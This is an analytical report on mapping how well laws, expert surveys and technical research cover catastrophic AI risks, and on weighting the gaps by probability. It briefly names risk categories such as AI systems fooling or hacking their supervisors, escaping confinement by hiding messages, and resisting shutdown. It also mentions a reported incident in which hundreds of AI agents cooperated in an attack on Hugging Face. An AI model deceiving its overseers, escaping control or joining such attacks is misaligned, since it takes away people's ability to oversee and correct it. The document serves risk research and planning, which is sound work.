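The MIT AI Risk Initiative advises readers to treat the scores as signs of broad patterns, not precise measurements, partly because the model over-scores language about governance. The most over-scored category is probably "governance failure", the risk that oversight will be inadequate or fail to keep up with AI. The rubric limits this category to documents that describe how oversight might fail, but this evidently did not prevent the over-scoring. An earlier version of the map, the Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, warned in a note that the model was misapplying the category and that its high coverage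 was not a usable finding. The current version still reports this finding but no longer includes the warning.

Using several models and checking that they agree would not solve the problem, because they can make the same mistake. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) reports such a check for a different task, classifying the instructions that programmers write for AI coding tools. Agreement was measured with kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Three Claude models agreed with one another at 0.67 to 0.80, but with human annotators at only 0.46 to 0.52. A planner who saw only the agreement among models would have thought the classifications were reliable.

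People can check every cell of a smaller table. Saeri, Graham and colleagues also used a language model to read company documents, but people then reviewed the result for each company and each risk, 4,800 cells in all. For the MIT map, the MIT AI Risk Initiative relies on spot checks while a systematic validation study continues. A planner with limited time could first check all the positive scores in the rarest rows. Nine documents on multi-agent risks would take about an afternoon. This would catch false mentions, but finding mentions the model missed would still require checking a sample of the blank cells.

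### Breadth and depth in US federal documents

Hung and colleagues used the MIT scores to study 684 US federal documents whose last major activity, such as proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. They looked at the 24 risks and 14 sectors of the economy.

Their two main measures are breadth and depth. Breadth is the share of all 684 documents that mention a risk, meaning they score 2 or 3 on it. Depth is the share of those documents that score 3. For example, 251 documents mention competitive dynamics (developers or countries racing at the expense of safety), so its breadth is 251 ÷ 684, or 37%. Of those, 41 give it good coverage, a score of 3, so its depth is 41 ÷ 251, or 16%.

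The risks most relevant to catastrophe compare as follows, with false information included for contrast:

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents with good coverage | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 37% | 41 | 16% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 | 33% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 112 | 16% | 48 | 43% |
| False information | 91 | 13% | 25 | 27% |
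| Misalignment | 38 | 6% | 10 | 26% |
| Power centralisation | 21 | 3% | 1 | 5% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1% | 1 | 11% |

More than twice as many documents mention competitive dynamics as mention weapons and cyberattacks, but weapons and cyberattacks get good coverage in more documents. Politicians often mention a race with China or between companies, and it is much harder to write a procedure for slowing such a race than to mention it.

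Breadth can also make very different rows look the same. Misalignment, toxic content and environmental harm each appear in 38 documents, but toxic content gets good coverage in 17, misalignment in ten, and environmental harm in two.

Depth becomes unreliable when few documents mention a risk. Multi-agent risks appear to have more than twice the depth of power centralisation, but each has only one document with good coverage. One more such document would nearly double either risk's depth. For rows like these, it is better to report counts without percentages.

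The weapons row is also in some doubt, because the appendix to Hung and colleagues' paper prints the definition of weapons and cyberattacks beside the counts for fraud, and vice versa. This may be only a layout error. If the labels are wrong instead, weapons and cyberattacks would have 160 mentions and 62 documents with good coverage, and would lead competitive dynamics on good coverage by a wider margin.

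None of the 24 risks has a depth above 50%, and more than half are below a third. No document mentions AI welfare. Governance failure has the most documents with good coverage, 107 out of 267 mentions, but it is also the category the model had trouble interpreting.

The results for sectors look similar, except for national security (415 documents) and public administration (392 documents), which both have a depth of almost 70%. Every other sector has a depth below 50%. Finance appears in only 93 documents, although a panel of 272 experts rated it extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks.

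Hung and colleagues try to measure this mismatch. They convert the experts' five-point rating of a sector's vulnerability to a given risk to a scale from 0 to 1, then subtract the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector. Finance has the top rating for fraud, which converts to 1, and appears in 20% of the documents that mention fraud, so the gap is about 0.8. They then combine each sector's gaps across all 24 risks, giving large gaps extra weight. A second version also takes depth into account. Finance has the largest combined gap in the first version, and finance and health care have the largest in the second.

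By the formula's odd standard, the gap on fraud would disappear only if every federal document that mentioned fraud also mentioned finance, including documents about, say, fake celebrity videos. Hung and colleagues recognise this and ask readers to use the scores only to rank sectors. Even the ranking assumes that a sector needs documents in proportion to its vulnerability, but a single strong banking rule could do more than fifty documents that mention banks.

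### Why a thin row may not be a regulatory gap

AGORA covers only texts that deal directly with AI, and typically leaves out general laws that apply to it. If it has few documents on a risk, the government may have neglected that risk, or may have addressed it through general laws. Laws against making biological weapons, for example, apply whether or not the attacker used a language model. A law that required companies to screen DNA orders would probably be missing from AGORA too, unless it discussed AI. The most useful intervention in the pandemic row could therefore be in force but not marked in the matrix.

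Hung and colleagues make the same point about finance and health care, which have the largest gaps in their study but are heavily regulated in general. Their study also excludes state and local law, and some national security documents may be classified. They still think AI could create problems that older rules don't fully address, such as decisions that nobody can explain. A planner would have to read the older rules to find out whether they cover each step of the route.

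The counts also make coverage look better than it is because the 684 documents include bills that Congress has not passed alongside laws in force. A member of Congress can add a mark to the table by introducing a bill, even if it never gets a vote and so never takes effect. Hung and colleagues therefore describe their results as a measure of "documentary attention".

Each document also counts equally, whatever its importance. Hung and colleagues mention a section of an act on flood monitoring that sets up a research fellowship at the National Weather Service and lists AI as a possible research priority. That section counts as much as a major executive order.

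Omitting general laws lowers the counts and including failed bills raises them, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. Biological weapons were illegal long before modern AI, so the archive probably understates the protection in that row. Multi-agent risks are so new that few older laws address them directly. A planner could reduce both problems by keeping separate columns for general laws, AI laws in force, and proposals.

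### Grading enforcement

Instead of reading hundreds of documents for detail, Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored 21 prominent instruments, including laws, international declarations and companies' own safety policies, against 29 risks. The scale runs from 0 to 3:

- 0 means the instrument does not address the risk.
- 1 means it mentions the risk but contains nothing that would act on it.
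- 2 means it has specific requirements or recommended practices.
- 3 means it backs specific provisions with audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body.

The average over all 609 cells was 0.64, well below the score for a bare mention. When Franklin grouped the risks into eight categories, 58% of the cells scored 0, 30% scored 1, 10% scored 2, and 2% scored 3. Nearly all the cells that scored 3 belonged to two EU laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act.

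The top grade makes Franklin's scale more useful than the MIT rubric for telling promises from obligations. Under the MIT rubric, a detailed voluntary policy and a detailed law with fines would both get the highest score. The distinction matters in Schwab and colleagues' study of twenty jurisdictions. Eleven had at least one provision in each of the four areas studied, such as risk assessment and incident reporting, but only 22% of all provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

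Franklin's top grade, a score of 3, still measures intentions. Franklin acknowledges that it does not mean a policy is good or effective. Enforcement could be weak, or a well-enforced rule could require the wrong thing.

Some of the scores are also hard to reconcile. Franklin gives a 2.3 for alignment and control to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, but also says that no corporate instrument scored 3 on any risk. If the category score is an average, it can't exceed 2 without at least one 3. Franklin has published the reasoning behind each score, so readers can check individual cells, but the category scores need caution.

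Several of the 29 rows seem to be interventions instead of risks, and would work better as columns. Franklin lists "deceptive alignment monitoring" and "crisis coordination mechanisms" among eleven entries with almost no coverage. A zero for the first means that the instruments don't require anyone to watch for models that only pretend to be aligned. The instruments might still reduce the danger, for example by restricting what such a model could do.

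American state laws may be missing. Franklin's post names seven of the 21 instruments, and those seven don't include California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315, all of which are aimed at large AI developers. Hung and colleagues' study leaves these laws out because it covers only federal documents. A planner using either table to find gaps in American law would need to add them.

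Adding the three enforceable laws could lower Franklin's average. If each law scored 3 on five of the 29 risks and 0 on the rest, the total score would rise by 45, but the table would gain 87 cells. The average would fall from 0.64 to about 0.62, making governance look slightly worse. An average over all cells undervalues laws that concentrate on a few risks. The highest score in each row is a better guide, because each route needs at least one strong defence against it, and being mentioned in all 21 instruments adds little.

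The choice of columns can matter even more than the scale. In Hung and colleagues' study, misalignment is one of the less common risks, appearing in 6% of documents. In Franklin's, "alignment and control" has the highest average of the eight categories, at 1.04. Franklin chose instruments partly for their relevance to the most advanced AI and included the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which concentrate on this kind of risk. Both results can be right, because AI companies have written a good deal about misalignment while the federal government has written very little.

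### Asking experts to fill the cells

Planners can also ask experts whether an intervention would work. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts whether 27 measures would work against four risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, harmful bias, and a combined category of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers and other threats to public health. The survey is still a useful example of the method, but its results are now mainly of historical interest because the experts were judging models of about GPT-4o's level.

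The experts rated how strongly they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce each risk. Between 70% and 91%, depending on the risk, agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would help. For independent audits before a model's release, the range was 62% to 87%. Eight measures had majority support for all four risks. Support was more mixed for some others, including stronger information security and a ban on high-stakes uses.

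Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well, and that a capable regulator supervised them. A mark therefore means that a measure would help if it succeeded under these generous assumptions. Several participants worried about how much depended on them. In practice, a company might choose a friendly auditor, or a regulator might lack the staff to read the reports.

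When nearly every cell is positive, the table can't help anyone choose, because a planner would get the same answers for bias as for nuclear weapons. The eight leading measures would each get a mark in all four rows, so no row would be empty or have only one defence, and every column would appear to serve several risks.

Agreement does not measure the size of an effect. If 80% of experts agree that a measure would reduce a risk, they may all expect it to remove a tenth of the risk, or nine-tenths. Small differences in agreement also mean little. Even if the 76 experts had been a random sample, a figure near 50% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The sample was not random, since only a quarter of the people invited completed the survey, and just 8% of those who did worked in industry.

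Uuk and colleagues also asked each expert to pick the ten measures that would work best in combination. This separates the measures better, because choosing one means leaving another out. Nearly two-thirds picked independent audits. If everyone chose ten of the 27, the average measure would be on 37% of the lists, so the 40% threshold that Uuk and colleagues used as one test for their eight priority measures is only slightly above average. The experts also chose one list for all four risks together, so their choices can help rank the columns but can't fill the individual cells.

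For a coverage matrix, it would be better to ask experts how much of a particular risk would remain with a measure in place, first if it were carried out well and then if it were carried out as they expect. The answers would be rough, but planners could use them directly to calculate the remaining risk. The question should also describe a specific route to catastrophe. Participants told Uuk and colleagues that scenarios, such as a state using AI to develop a new pathogen or a malicious group retraining a model, would have made their answers more precise. The survey's four risks did not include takeover by a misaligned system, so planners would have to ask about that separately.

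Lists of interventions rarely supply these links. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) collected measures from 13 existing frameworks and found the field fragmented, with inconsistent terminology. They considered grouping the measures by the risk each one addresses but chose a different structure, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's web page about the project. An early version of the report left matching measures to risks for future work. The collected measures are a good source of columns for a coverage matrix, but planners still have to mark which risks each one addresses.

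## Finding neglected problems in technical research

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) provides data for a coverage matrix of technical alignment research. It lists about 70 research agendas active in the year to November 2025. An agenda is a line of work, such as interpretability by reverse engineering, that many papers and organisations may share. For most agendas, the review estimates how many people work on them and names the alignment problems the work could help to solve. The problems can serve as rows and the agendas as columns.

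The problems come from *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023), in which David Dalrymple (davidad) listed 13 problems to explain how one proposal, Safeguarded AI, would deal with each. They are technical and political obstacles to making advanced AI safe, not routes to catastrophe.

Shallow Review's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists the number of agendas for each problem. In the table, a "pivotal process" is a course of action that would be enough to prevent an AI catastrophe, and "superintelligence" is AI far more capable than people.

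| No. | Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human values are hard to specify, and small errors could be catastrophic | 24 |
| 2 | An AI with a goal has reasons to resist shutdown or correction, so accepting them ("corrigibility") does not come naturally | 6 |
| 3 | Pivotal processes may require dangerous AI capabilities | 1 |
| 4 | Goals learned in training may go wrong in new situations ("misgeneralisation") | 29 |
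| 5 | Self-preservation and resources are useful for almost any goal ("instrumental convergence") | 8 |
| 6 | Pivotal processes may need plans too complex for people to check | 0 |
| 7 | Superintelligence can fool human supervisors | 26 |
| 8 | Superintelligence can hack the software that supervises it | 13 |
| 9 | Superintelligent systems might agree to combine their values, and humans could not join as equals | 3 |
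| 10 | Humanlike minds are not necessarily safe | 3 |
| 11 | Someone else may deploy unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
| 12 | A confined AI might escape, for example by hiding messages in its output | 8 |
| 13 | Pivotal processes should be fair to everyone | 4 |

Misgeneralisation, fooling supervisors and specifying values have 79 of the 128 marks, or 62%. Problems 3, 6, 9, 10 and 11 have low counts, but most of these counts have explanations other than neglect, so a funder who only counted marks would overestimate how many problems researchers are neglecting.

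### Testing the low counts

According to Shallow Review's *Methodology*, a mark is a best guess that an agenda would affect the problem if it succeeded. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and were not specialists in most of the topics. That is reasonable for a survey of a whole field, but it makes a blank weak evidence that an agenda is irrelevant.

Problem 6, the empty row, is a good example. davidad proposes that people check a much simpler specification of what the plan must and must not do, written in a formal language, instead of checking the plan itself. Software would then look for a mathematical proof that the plan meets the specification. This is the idea behind Guaranteed-Safe AI, an agenda that Arb Research marked for five other problems but not for this one. Debate, in which AI systems argue so that a human can judge questions too hard to judge unaided, arguably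 deserves a mark as well.

davidad offered an answer to all 13 problems, so a matrix based on davidad's own list would have no empty rows. But it would overstate coverage, because it would assume that the agenda succeeds, which is a big assumption. In the comments on the list, one reader doubted that formal checking could handle a model of the world, because there are too many possible situations. davidad replied that existing methods probably wouldn't scale well, and agreed that the hard part was building a suitable framework for modelling the world.

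Other blanks look like oversights. Arb Research lists work on lie detectors for AI models, which could flag deceptive answers, but doesn't mark it as addressing any problem, including models that fool their supervisors. AI control, which aims to keep a model from causing harm even if misaligned, has no marks either.

The counts also depend on how finely the reviewers divided the field. Ten of the 29 agendas for misgeneralisation are in the section on interpretability, as are six of the 26 for fooling supervisors. If Arb Research had treated interpretability as a single agenda, misgeneralisation would have 20 agendas and fooling supervisors 21, and the two would swap places at the top of the table without any change in the research being done.

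### Gaps created by the table's scope

Only three interventions are marked as addressing the route "Someone else deploys first": research on protecting training data from tampering, research on making freely downloadable models harder to misuse, and a programme at the company AE Studio that looks for overlooked alignment ideas. These would help only slightly, because a rival with enough computing power could still train an unsafe system from scratch.

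davidad's own answer to this problem is a worldwide limit on the computing power used for AI, with monitoring to enforce it. The problem as davidad states it includes someone stealing the dangerous system, and davidad says in a comment that it also covers misuse of superintelligence. But Arb Research left out most work on policy, misuse and resilience. It also excluded legislation, technical standards and highly secure data centres. The table therefore has a row for the problem but lacks nearly all the columns that would address it.

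Suppose a planner added five of the missing columns: limits on computing power, monitoring of data centres, laws on who may train large models, security against theft, and international agreements. Each would get a mark under the "if it succeeded" rule. The row would go from three marks to eight, the same number as the row for instrumental convergence, without anyone doing new work.

That would not show that the problem is under control, since few of the federal documents that mention competitive dynamics contain detailed measures. To judge the gap, a planner would need to look at the policies themselves rather than the Shallow Review.

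Scope affects problem 3 too. davidad accepts that preventing a catastrophe will require dangerous capabilities and proposes international negotiation over how to use them, which is also policy. The only technical agenda with a mark is Scientist AI, which aims to build systems that help explain the world but do not act in it.

Problems 9 and 10 may have few marks because developers could avoid them. For problem 10, the danger of humanlike minds (the example given is Joseph Stalin), davidad would avoid relying on such minds for world-changing tasks. For problem 9, davidad would keep superintelligent systems confined and take only limited, checked plans from them, so humans would never need to join a bargain over values. If those approaches work, neither problem needs a large research programme. But they might fail, and a company that chooses to train models to behave like people is not avoiding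 problem 10.

Arb Research also says that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that researchers can already turn into papers. It used public sources and largely ignored private documents. For a problem that nobody yet knows how to study, we would expect a low count whether people were quietly making progress or nobody was trying. Talking to researchers is probably the only way to find out which is true.

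Corrigibility is a technical problem within the review's scope, but it has only six agendas, most of them theoretical. The count misses some experiments. For example, Arb Research lists *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* under general testing, and neither of the categories where it appears is marked for corrigibility. Even so, corrigibility is a much better candidate for a real gap than "someone else deploys first".

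### Counting staff as well as agendas

An agenda with one researcher counts for as much as an agenda with 200, so it makes sense to count people too. Arb Research estimates staff in full-time equivalents, where two people working half-time count as one. Adding up its estimates gives these totals for eight of the problems:

| Problem | Agendas | Estimated staff |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling supervisors | 26 | 605–1,505+ |
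| Misgeneralisation | 29 | 577–1,367+ |
| Specifying values | 24 | 335–953 |
| Escape | 8 | 291–580+ |
| Hacking supervisors | 13 | 136–485 |
| Someone else first | 3 | 30–135 |
| Instrumental convergence | 8 | 29–85 |
| Corrigibility | 6 | 13–45 |

The totals have plus signs because Arb Research gives its estimates for some agendas only as "100+". A few agendas, including debate and agent foundations (the mathematical study of agency), have no estimate, so the true totals are somewhat higher.

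Ranking by staff instead of number of agendas changes the order in several places. Fooling supervisors moves ahead of misgeneralisation, though their staff ranges overlap so much that the difference means little. Escape probably ranks above hacking supervisors, despite having five fewer agendas. Escape and instrumental convergence have eight agendas each, but the low end of escape's staff range is at least three times the high end of instrumental convergence's.

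Corrigibility has twice as many agendas as "someone else deploys first" but probably fewer people working on it. The headcount estimates overlap here too, mainly because the range for work on downloadable models is 10 to 100. Tenfold ranges are common in the review. The estimates are 10 to 100 people for chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks the reasoning a model writes out before answering, and 5 to 50 for AI control.

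These totals count some people more than once, because they include an agenda's whole staff in every row where the agenda has a mark. Dividing each agenda's staff equally among its problems gives about 3 to 16 people for corrigibility and 28 to 125 for "someone else deploys first". These ranges no longer overlap, so the change in order still holds unless agent foundations has far more staff than its short list of names suggests.

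Staff totals can still make a row look better covered than it is. At least 200 of the people counted under escape work on safeguards or on red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses), and much of that work aims to stop users from getting harmful answers. Only two of the eight agendas are mainly about abilities a model would need to escape: tests of whether models can copy themselves to other computers, and tests of whether they can hide messages. Together they have between 11 and 30 people. A funder worried about escape would care more about that range than about the total of 291.

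The largest group is missing from the table. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on "iterative alignment", its name for the usual methods by which companies adjust a model's behaviour through training. That agenda has no marks, perhaps because the reviewers doubt it would solve davidad's problems, since their summary of the case for it is mostly a list of optimistic assumptions, such as that deception is hard for a model to get right first time. If a planner disagreed and marked it for specifying values, that row's minimum would rise from 335 people to more than 835.

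### What companies have reason to fund

Current staff counts are a poor guide to what will happen if a funder does nothing. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) tried to work that out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and put each in the one category that fitted it best.

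| Category | Papers |
|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 |

The top four categories account for 69 of the 80 papers. "Model organisms" are models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise misaligned to study them, much as biologists study mice.

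A company with a count of zero may still have worked on the problem. DeepMind had published work on how AI agents cooperate, but the search missed it, for example because the first author worked elsewhere or the title lacked the right keywords. Companies may also keep some research secret, especially work on robustness, because it could show attackers how to get past a model's defences.

Delaney and colleagues therefore also asked whether companies had reasons to do each kind of research, regardless of what they had published. They considered reputation, regulation and whether the research would make products more useful. All three give companies reason to work on human feedback, which keeps chatbots from insulting people, helps companies comply with rules on harmful content, and makes models much better at doing what users ask. Companies would pay for a lot of this work even if they didn't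 care about catastrophes.

Companies have little incentive to study model organisms. Publicity about a deliberately deceptive model could alarm people and encourage new regulation, and a company that had shown how its products could be unsafe might be easier to sue for negligence after an accident. No single company has much reason to work on multi-agent safety either, because when several companies' systems cause harm together, nobody knows whom to blame. Safety by design means replacing today's training methods with something fundamentally safer, and the benefits are too distant and uncertain for most businesses.

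Delaney and colleagues predicted that these three categories would stay unattractive to companies and might progress slowly without outside money. They expected companies to do somewhat more on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning. The increase in control work depended on outside researchers showing that it was promising.

By late 2025, some of this had come true. Arb Research listed control teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and 22 pieces of work on control across the field. Safety by design had grown too, but its funding came mainly from governments and philanthropists. The funders named for Guaranteed-Safe AI include the British research agency ARIA, which had committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, but none of the three companies.

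The prediction about model organisms was too pessimistic. In 2025 researchers found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely, which is called emergent misalignment. Arb Research counted 17 pieces of work on the topic and put the number of people working on it at between 10 and 50. OpenAI published on it despite the supposed risk to its reputation, and Anthropic published tests of lie detectors on a set of models deliberately made dishonest. Companies' incentives are evidently only a rough guide to what their researchers will do.

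Multi-agent safety was no longer at zero, but it was still small. Arb Research listed one agenda on theory, with about 10 people, and one on tools, with 10 to 15. DeepMind helped fund both. Several months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face, so the gap Delaney and colleagues had pointed out was probably real.

### Neglect over time

A research programme may take years to produce results, so a funder would like to know which problems will still be neglected by then. In an early table in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) scored research areas from 1 to 10 for how helpful they were to existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction and similar disasters. Critch also scored how neglected each area was in 2015 and 2020, and how neglected Critch expected it to be in 2030.

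Critch called the scores entirely subjective. The neglect scores measured whether an area had made enough technical progress, not how much people talked about it. Robustness to unfamiliar situations scored 5 for neglect for 2015, 3 for 2020 and 1 for 2030, and its helpfulness score was 1. Agent foundations scored 9, 8 and 7 for neglect in the same years, and its helpfulness score was 3. By these scores, agent foundations was the better choice in 2020 for someone who wanted to work on a neglected area, and would still be in 2030.

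But an area can stay neglected because people tried it and gave up. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose work Krakovna had defended, was long one of the main supporters of agent foundations. Delaney and colleagues note that it moved away from the area after becoming "increasingly pessimistic" that it would produce significant results in time. The institute's departure made agent foundations more neglected, but it also gave funders a reason to think that further work might not succeed.

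### Neglected for good reason

To tell a promising gap from a hopeless one, a planner needs an estimate of how much difference more money would make. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked specialists for one. They drew up a list of 105 technical research areas, and 53 people rated the areas they knew on two scales from 1 to 5:

- Importance is how strongly the person agrees that solving the area's main problems, and using the solutions, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm means more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
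- Tractability is how strongly the person agrees that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25. This penalises an area that does badly on either scale, but not as heavily as it should. An area that everyone thought was vital but completely hopeless would score 5 × 1 = 5 instead of zero.

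Forecasting which new abilities will appear as models grow ranked first, with a score of 21.25 (5 × 4.25). Tests of whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons ranked second, at 20.22, and tests for deception and scheming ranked third, at 20.19. These rankings are fragile. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and if one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5, it would have fallen to third. Only about a tenth of the 515 people O'Brien and colleagues invited took part, and 29 of the 105 areas were dropped for lack of ratings. Participants rated areas in their own specialities, which they may be inclined to think important.

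The survey is most useful for the areas that experts thought important but hard to advance. O'Brien and colleagues list nine with large gaps between the two scores. Six involve security:

- controlling access to models (4.75 for importance, 2.75 for tractability)
- securing the supply chain of software and hardware (4.57 and 3.00)
- preventing models from copying themselves out (4.00 and 2.75)
- protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model (4.50 and 3.25)
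- isolating the computers that run models (4.57 and 3.43)
- detecting tampered models or data (4.00 and 3.00)

The other three are about understanding or supervising models: working out how language models reason (5.00 and 3.50), finding out what a model knows but doesn't say (4.25 and 3.25), and building up human supervision step by step with AI help (4.00 and 3.22).

A low tractability score here means that $10 million over two years would not achieve much, though a larger or longer effort might. For AI security, O'Brien and colleagues recommend coordinated programmes that cost more than $10 million and last two to five years. A small foundation could therefore have a good reason not to fund weight protection, but a government would not. Protecting weights also matters for "someone else deploys first", since a thief who copies a model's weights doesn't need to train a model. The Shallow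 Review left out most such security work, so its table would not have shown this gap.

It is less clear that a bigger budget would be enough for research on understanding models, because nobody yet knows what a complete explanation of a language model's reasoning would look like. Secure hardware is expensive, but engineers broadly know what they are trying to build.

The survey has no score for neglect. The web page for IAPS's *Expert Survey*, from the think tank behind the study, calls dangerous-capability tests and some other leading areas "undercapitalized relative to risk", but the survey didn't measure spending. Its main direct evidence is that five of the 31 people who favoured the leading approaches named a lack of money for top talent as the main bottleneck. Arb Research's staff estimates can fill some of this gap. The two sources divide the field differently, so the matches below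 are approximate:

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Estimated staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for deception, scheming and awareness of being tested | 4.75 | 4.25 | 90–210 |
| Tests for help with weapons of mass destruction | 4.67 | 4.33 | 10–50 |
| Multi-agent safety | 4.43–4.57 | 3.86–4.14 | 20–25 |
| Controlling untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 5–50 |
| Finding out what a model knows but doesn't say | 4.25 | 3.25 | 20–40 |

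Multi-agent safety and the last area have similar numbers of staff, so they would look about equally neglected in a table that listed only headcount, but the experts thought $10 million would go further in multi-agent safety. Tests for deception score even higher on both scales, but at least 90 people already worked on them, so another researcher would probably add less there than in multi-agent safety.

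These figures are from 2025, and Arb Research thinks the field is growing by about 20% a year. The estimate for multi-agent safety most needs updating, because the attack on Hugging Face has probably drawn more people into that area.

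## Weighting routes by probability and severity

Counts of agendas, documents or staff leave out how likely each route is. Two rows with three marks each look equally well covered, even if one route has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe and the other has a 0.1% chance. The first route is 200 times as likely, so it gets 1/200 as much effort per unit of risk.

A planner can correct for this by giving each row a route weight, which is the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by its severity. This product is the route's expected harm, and the corrected measure of coverage is:

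effort per unit of expected harm = effort ÷ (probability × severity)

The routes in the rows with the lowest results are the most likely to be neglected. The probability should account for existing defences, because a funder can only reduce the remaining risk.

A severe but unlikely route can outweigh a likely one. A 10% chance of an event that kills a million people has an expected toll of 100,000 deaths. A 0.1% chance of an event that kills all 8 billion people has an expected toll of 8 million, so the second route deserves 80 times the weight even though it is 100 times less likely.

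### The MIT Delphi study

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries for probabilities concerning the 24 risks in the MIT repository. Planners can use these probabilities as weights. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. It had three rounds, from September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed them all.

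The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how much harm they expected from it over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a comparable harm that is hard to count, such as the global collapse of democracy.

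They did this for two scenarios. In "Business as Usual", governments and organisations keep up their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. In "Pragmatic Mitigations", they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The average probabilities of catastrophe were:

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
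| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | – | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The 17% figure for misalignment comes from adding back the eight-point fall that Saeri and colleagues report between the scenarios. Their five most severe risks include false information but not misalignment, even though the experts thought misalignment more likely to be catastrophic. The ranking uses the average over all five levels of harm, so a risk that will probably do moderate damage can outrank one that will probably do little but might be disastrous. The top five were also nearly tied, at 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5. For a matrix about catastrophes, the probability of the highest level of harm is a better weight than the average severity score.

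Because some of the risks overlap, a planner shouldn't add the percentages together.

### Why the fall between scenarios does not measure tractability

Dangerous capabilities fell by ten percentage points between the two scenarios, and power centralisation fell by about seven. This difference does not necessarily mean that money would achieve more against dangerous capabilities.

Saeri and colleagues warn that the larger falls have several possible explanations. The experts may have thought those risks were easier to reduce, or believed that work on them was already under way. Risks that start higher also have further to fall. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

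Dangerous capabilities lost about 44% of its original probability, and power centralisation lost a similar share, about 39%. Competitive dynamics fell by the same ten points as dangerous capabilities but started lower, so it lost about 58%.

The experts may also have imagined quite different mitigations, since the survey described them only as pragmatic and cost-effective. One might have pictured voluntary testing by companies, and another a licensing law. The survey did not ask what the mitigations would cost, either. A funder would start with the seven-point fall if it cost $1 billion and the ten-point fall cost $50 billion.

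More specific questions would produce more useful risk estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. They then estimated how that risk would change under various combinations of AI abilities and safeguards. A cell in a coverage matrix needs estimates like these, which link a change in risk to particular measures.

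### Dividing federal documents by probability

The Delphi probabilities can serve as weights for Hung and colleagues' counts of US federal documents. This calculation leaves out severity because the Delphi study puts all catastrophes in one category. For power centralisation, dividing 21 documents by 18.0 percentage points gives about 1.2 documents per point. The table also shows the results for only the documents with good coverage of a risk, meaning that a language model judged them to contain detailed measures.

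| Risk | Mentions | Mentions per point | Good coverage | Good coverage per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power centralisation | 21 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Misalignment | 38 | 2.2 | 10 | 0.6 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 112 | 5.3 | 48 | 2.3 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 5.7 | 40 | 1.9 |
| False information | 91 | 7.1 | 25 | 2.0 |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 15.1 | 41 | 2.5 |

Weighting changes the order of some rows. False information has fewer mentions than weapons and cyberattacks, but more mentions per point of risk. The two largest gaps were already visible in the raw document counts, because the probabilities vary much less than the counts do. The highest probability in the table is less than twice the lowest, while competitive dynamics has 12 times as many mentions as power centralisation.

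Counting only good coverage lowers the figure for competitive dynamics from nearly three times the figure for weapons and cyberattacks to about the same level. Power centralisation and misalignment still have the lowest figures, although the figure for power centralisation depends on a single document.

Multi-agent risks might rank even lower on mentions per percentage point of probability. Only nine documents mention them, so the ratio would be 0.9 if their probability of catastrophe were 10%. The experts gave every risk a probability above 5% even with mitigations, so the ratio is at most about 1.8.

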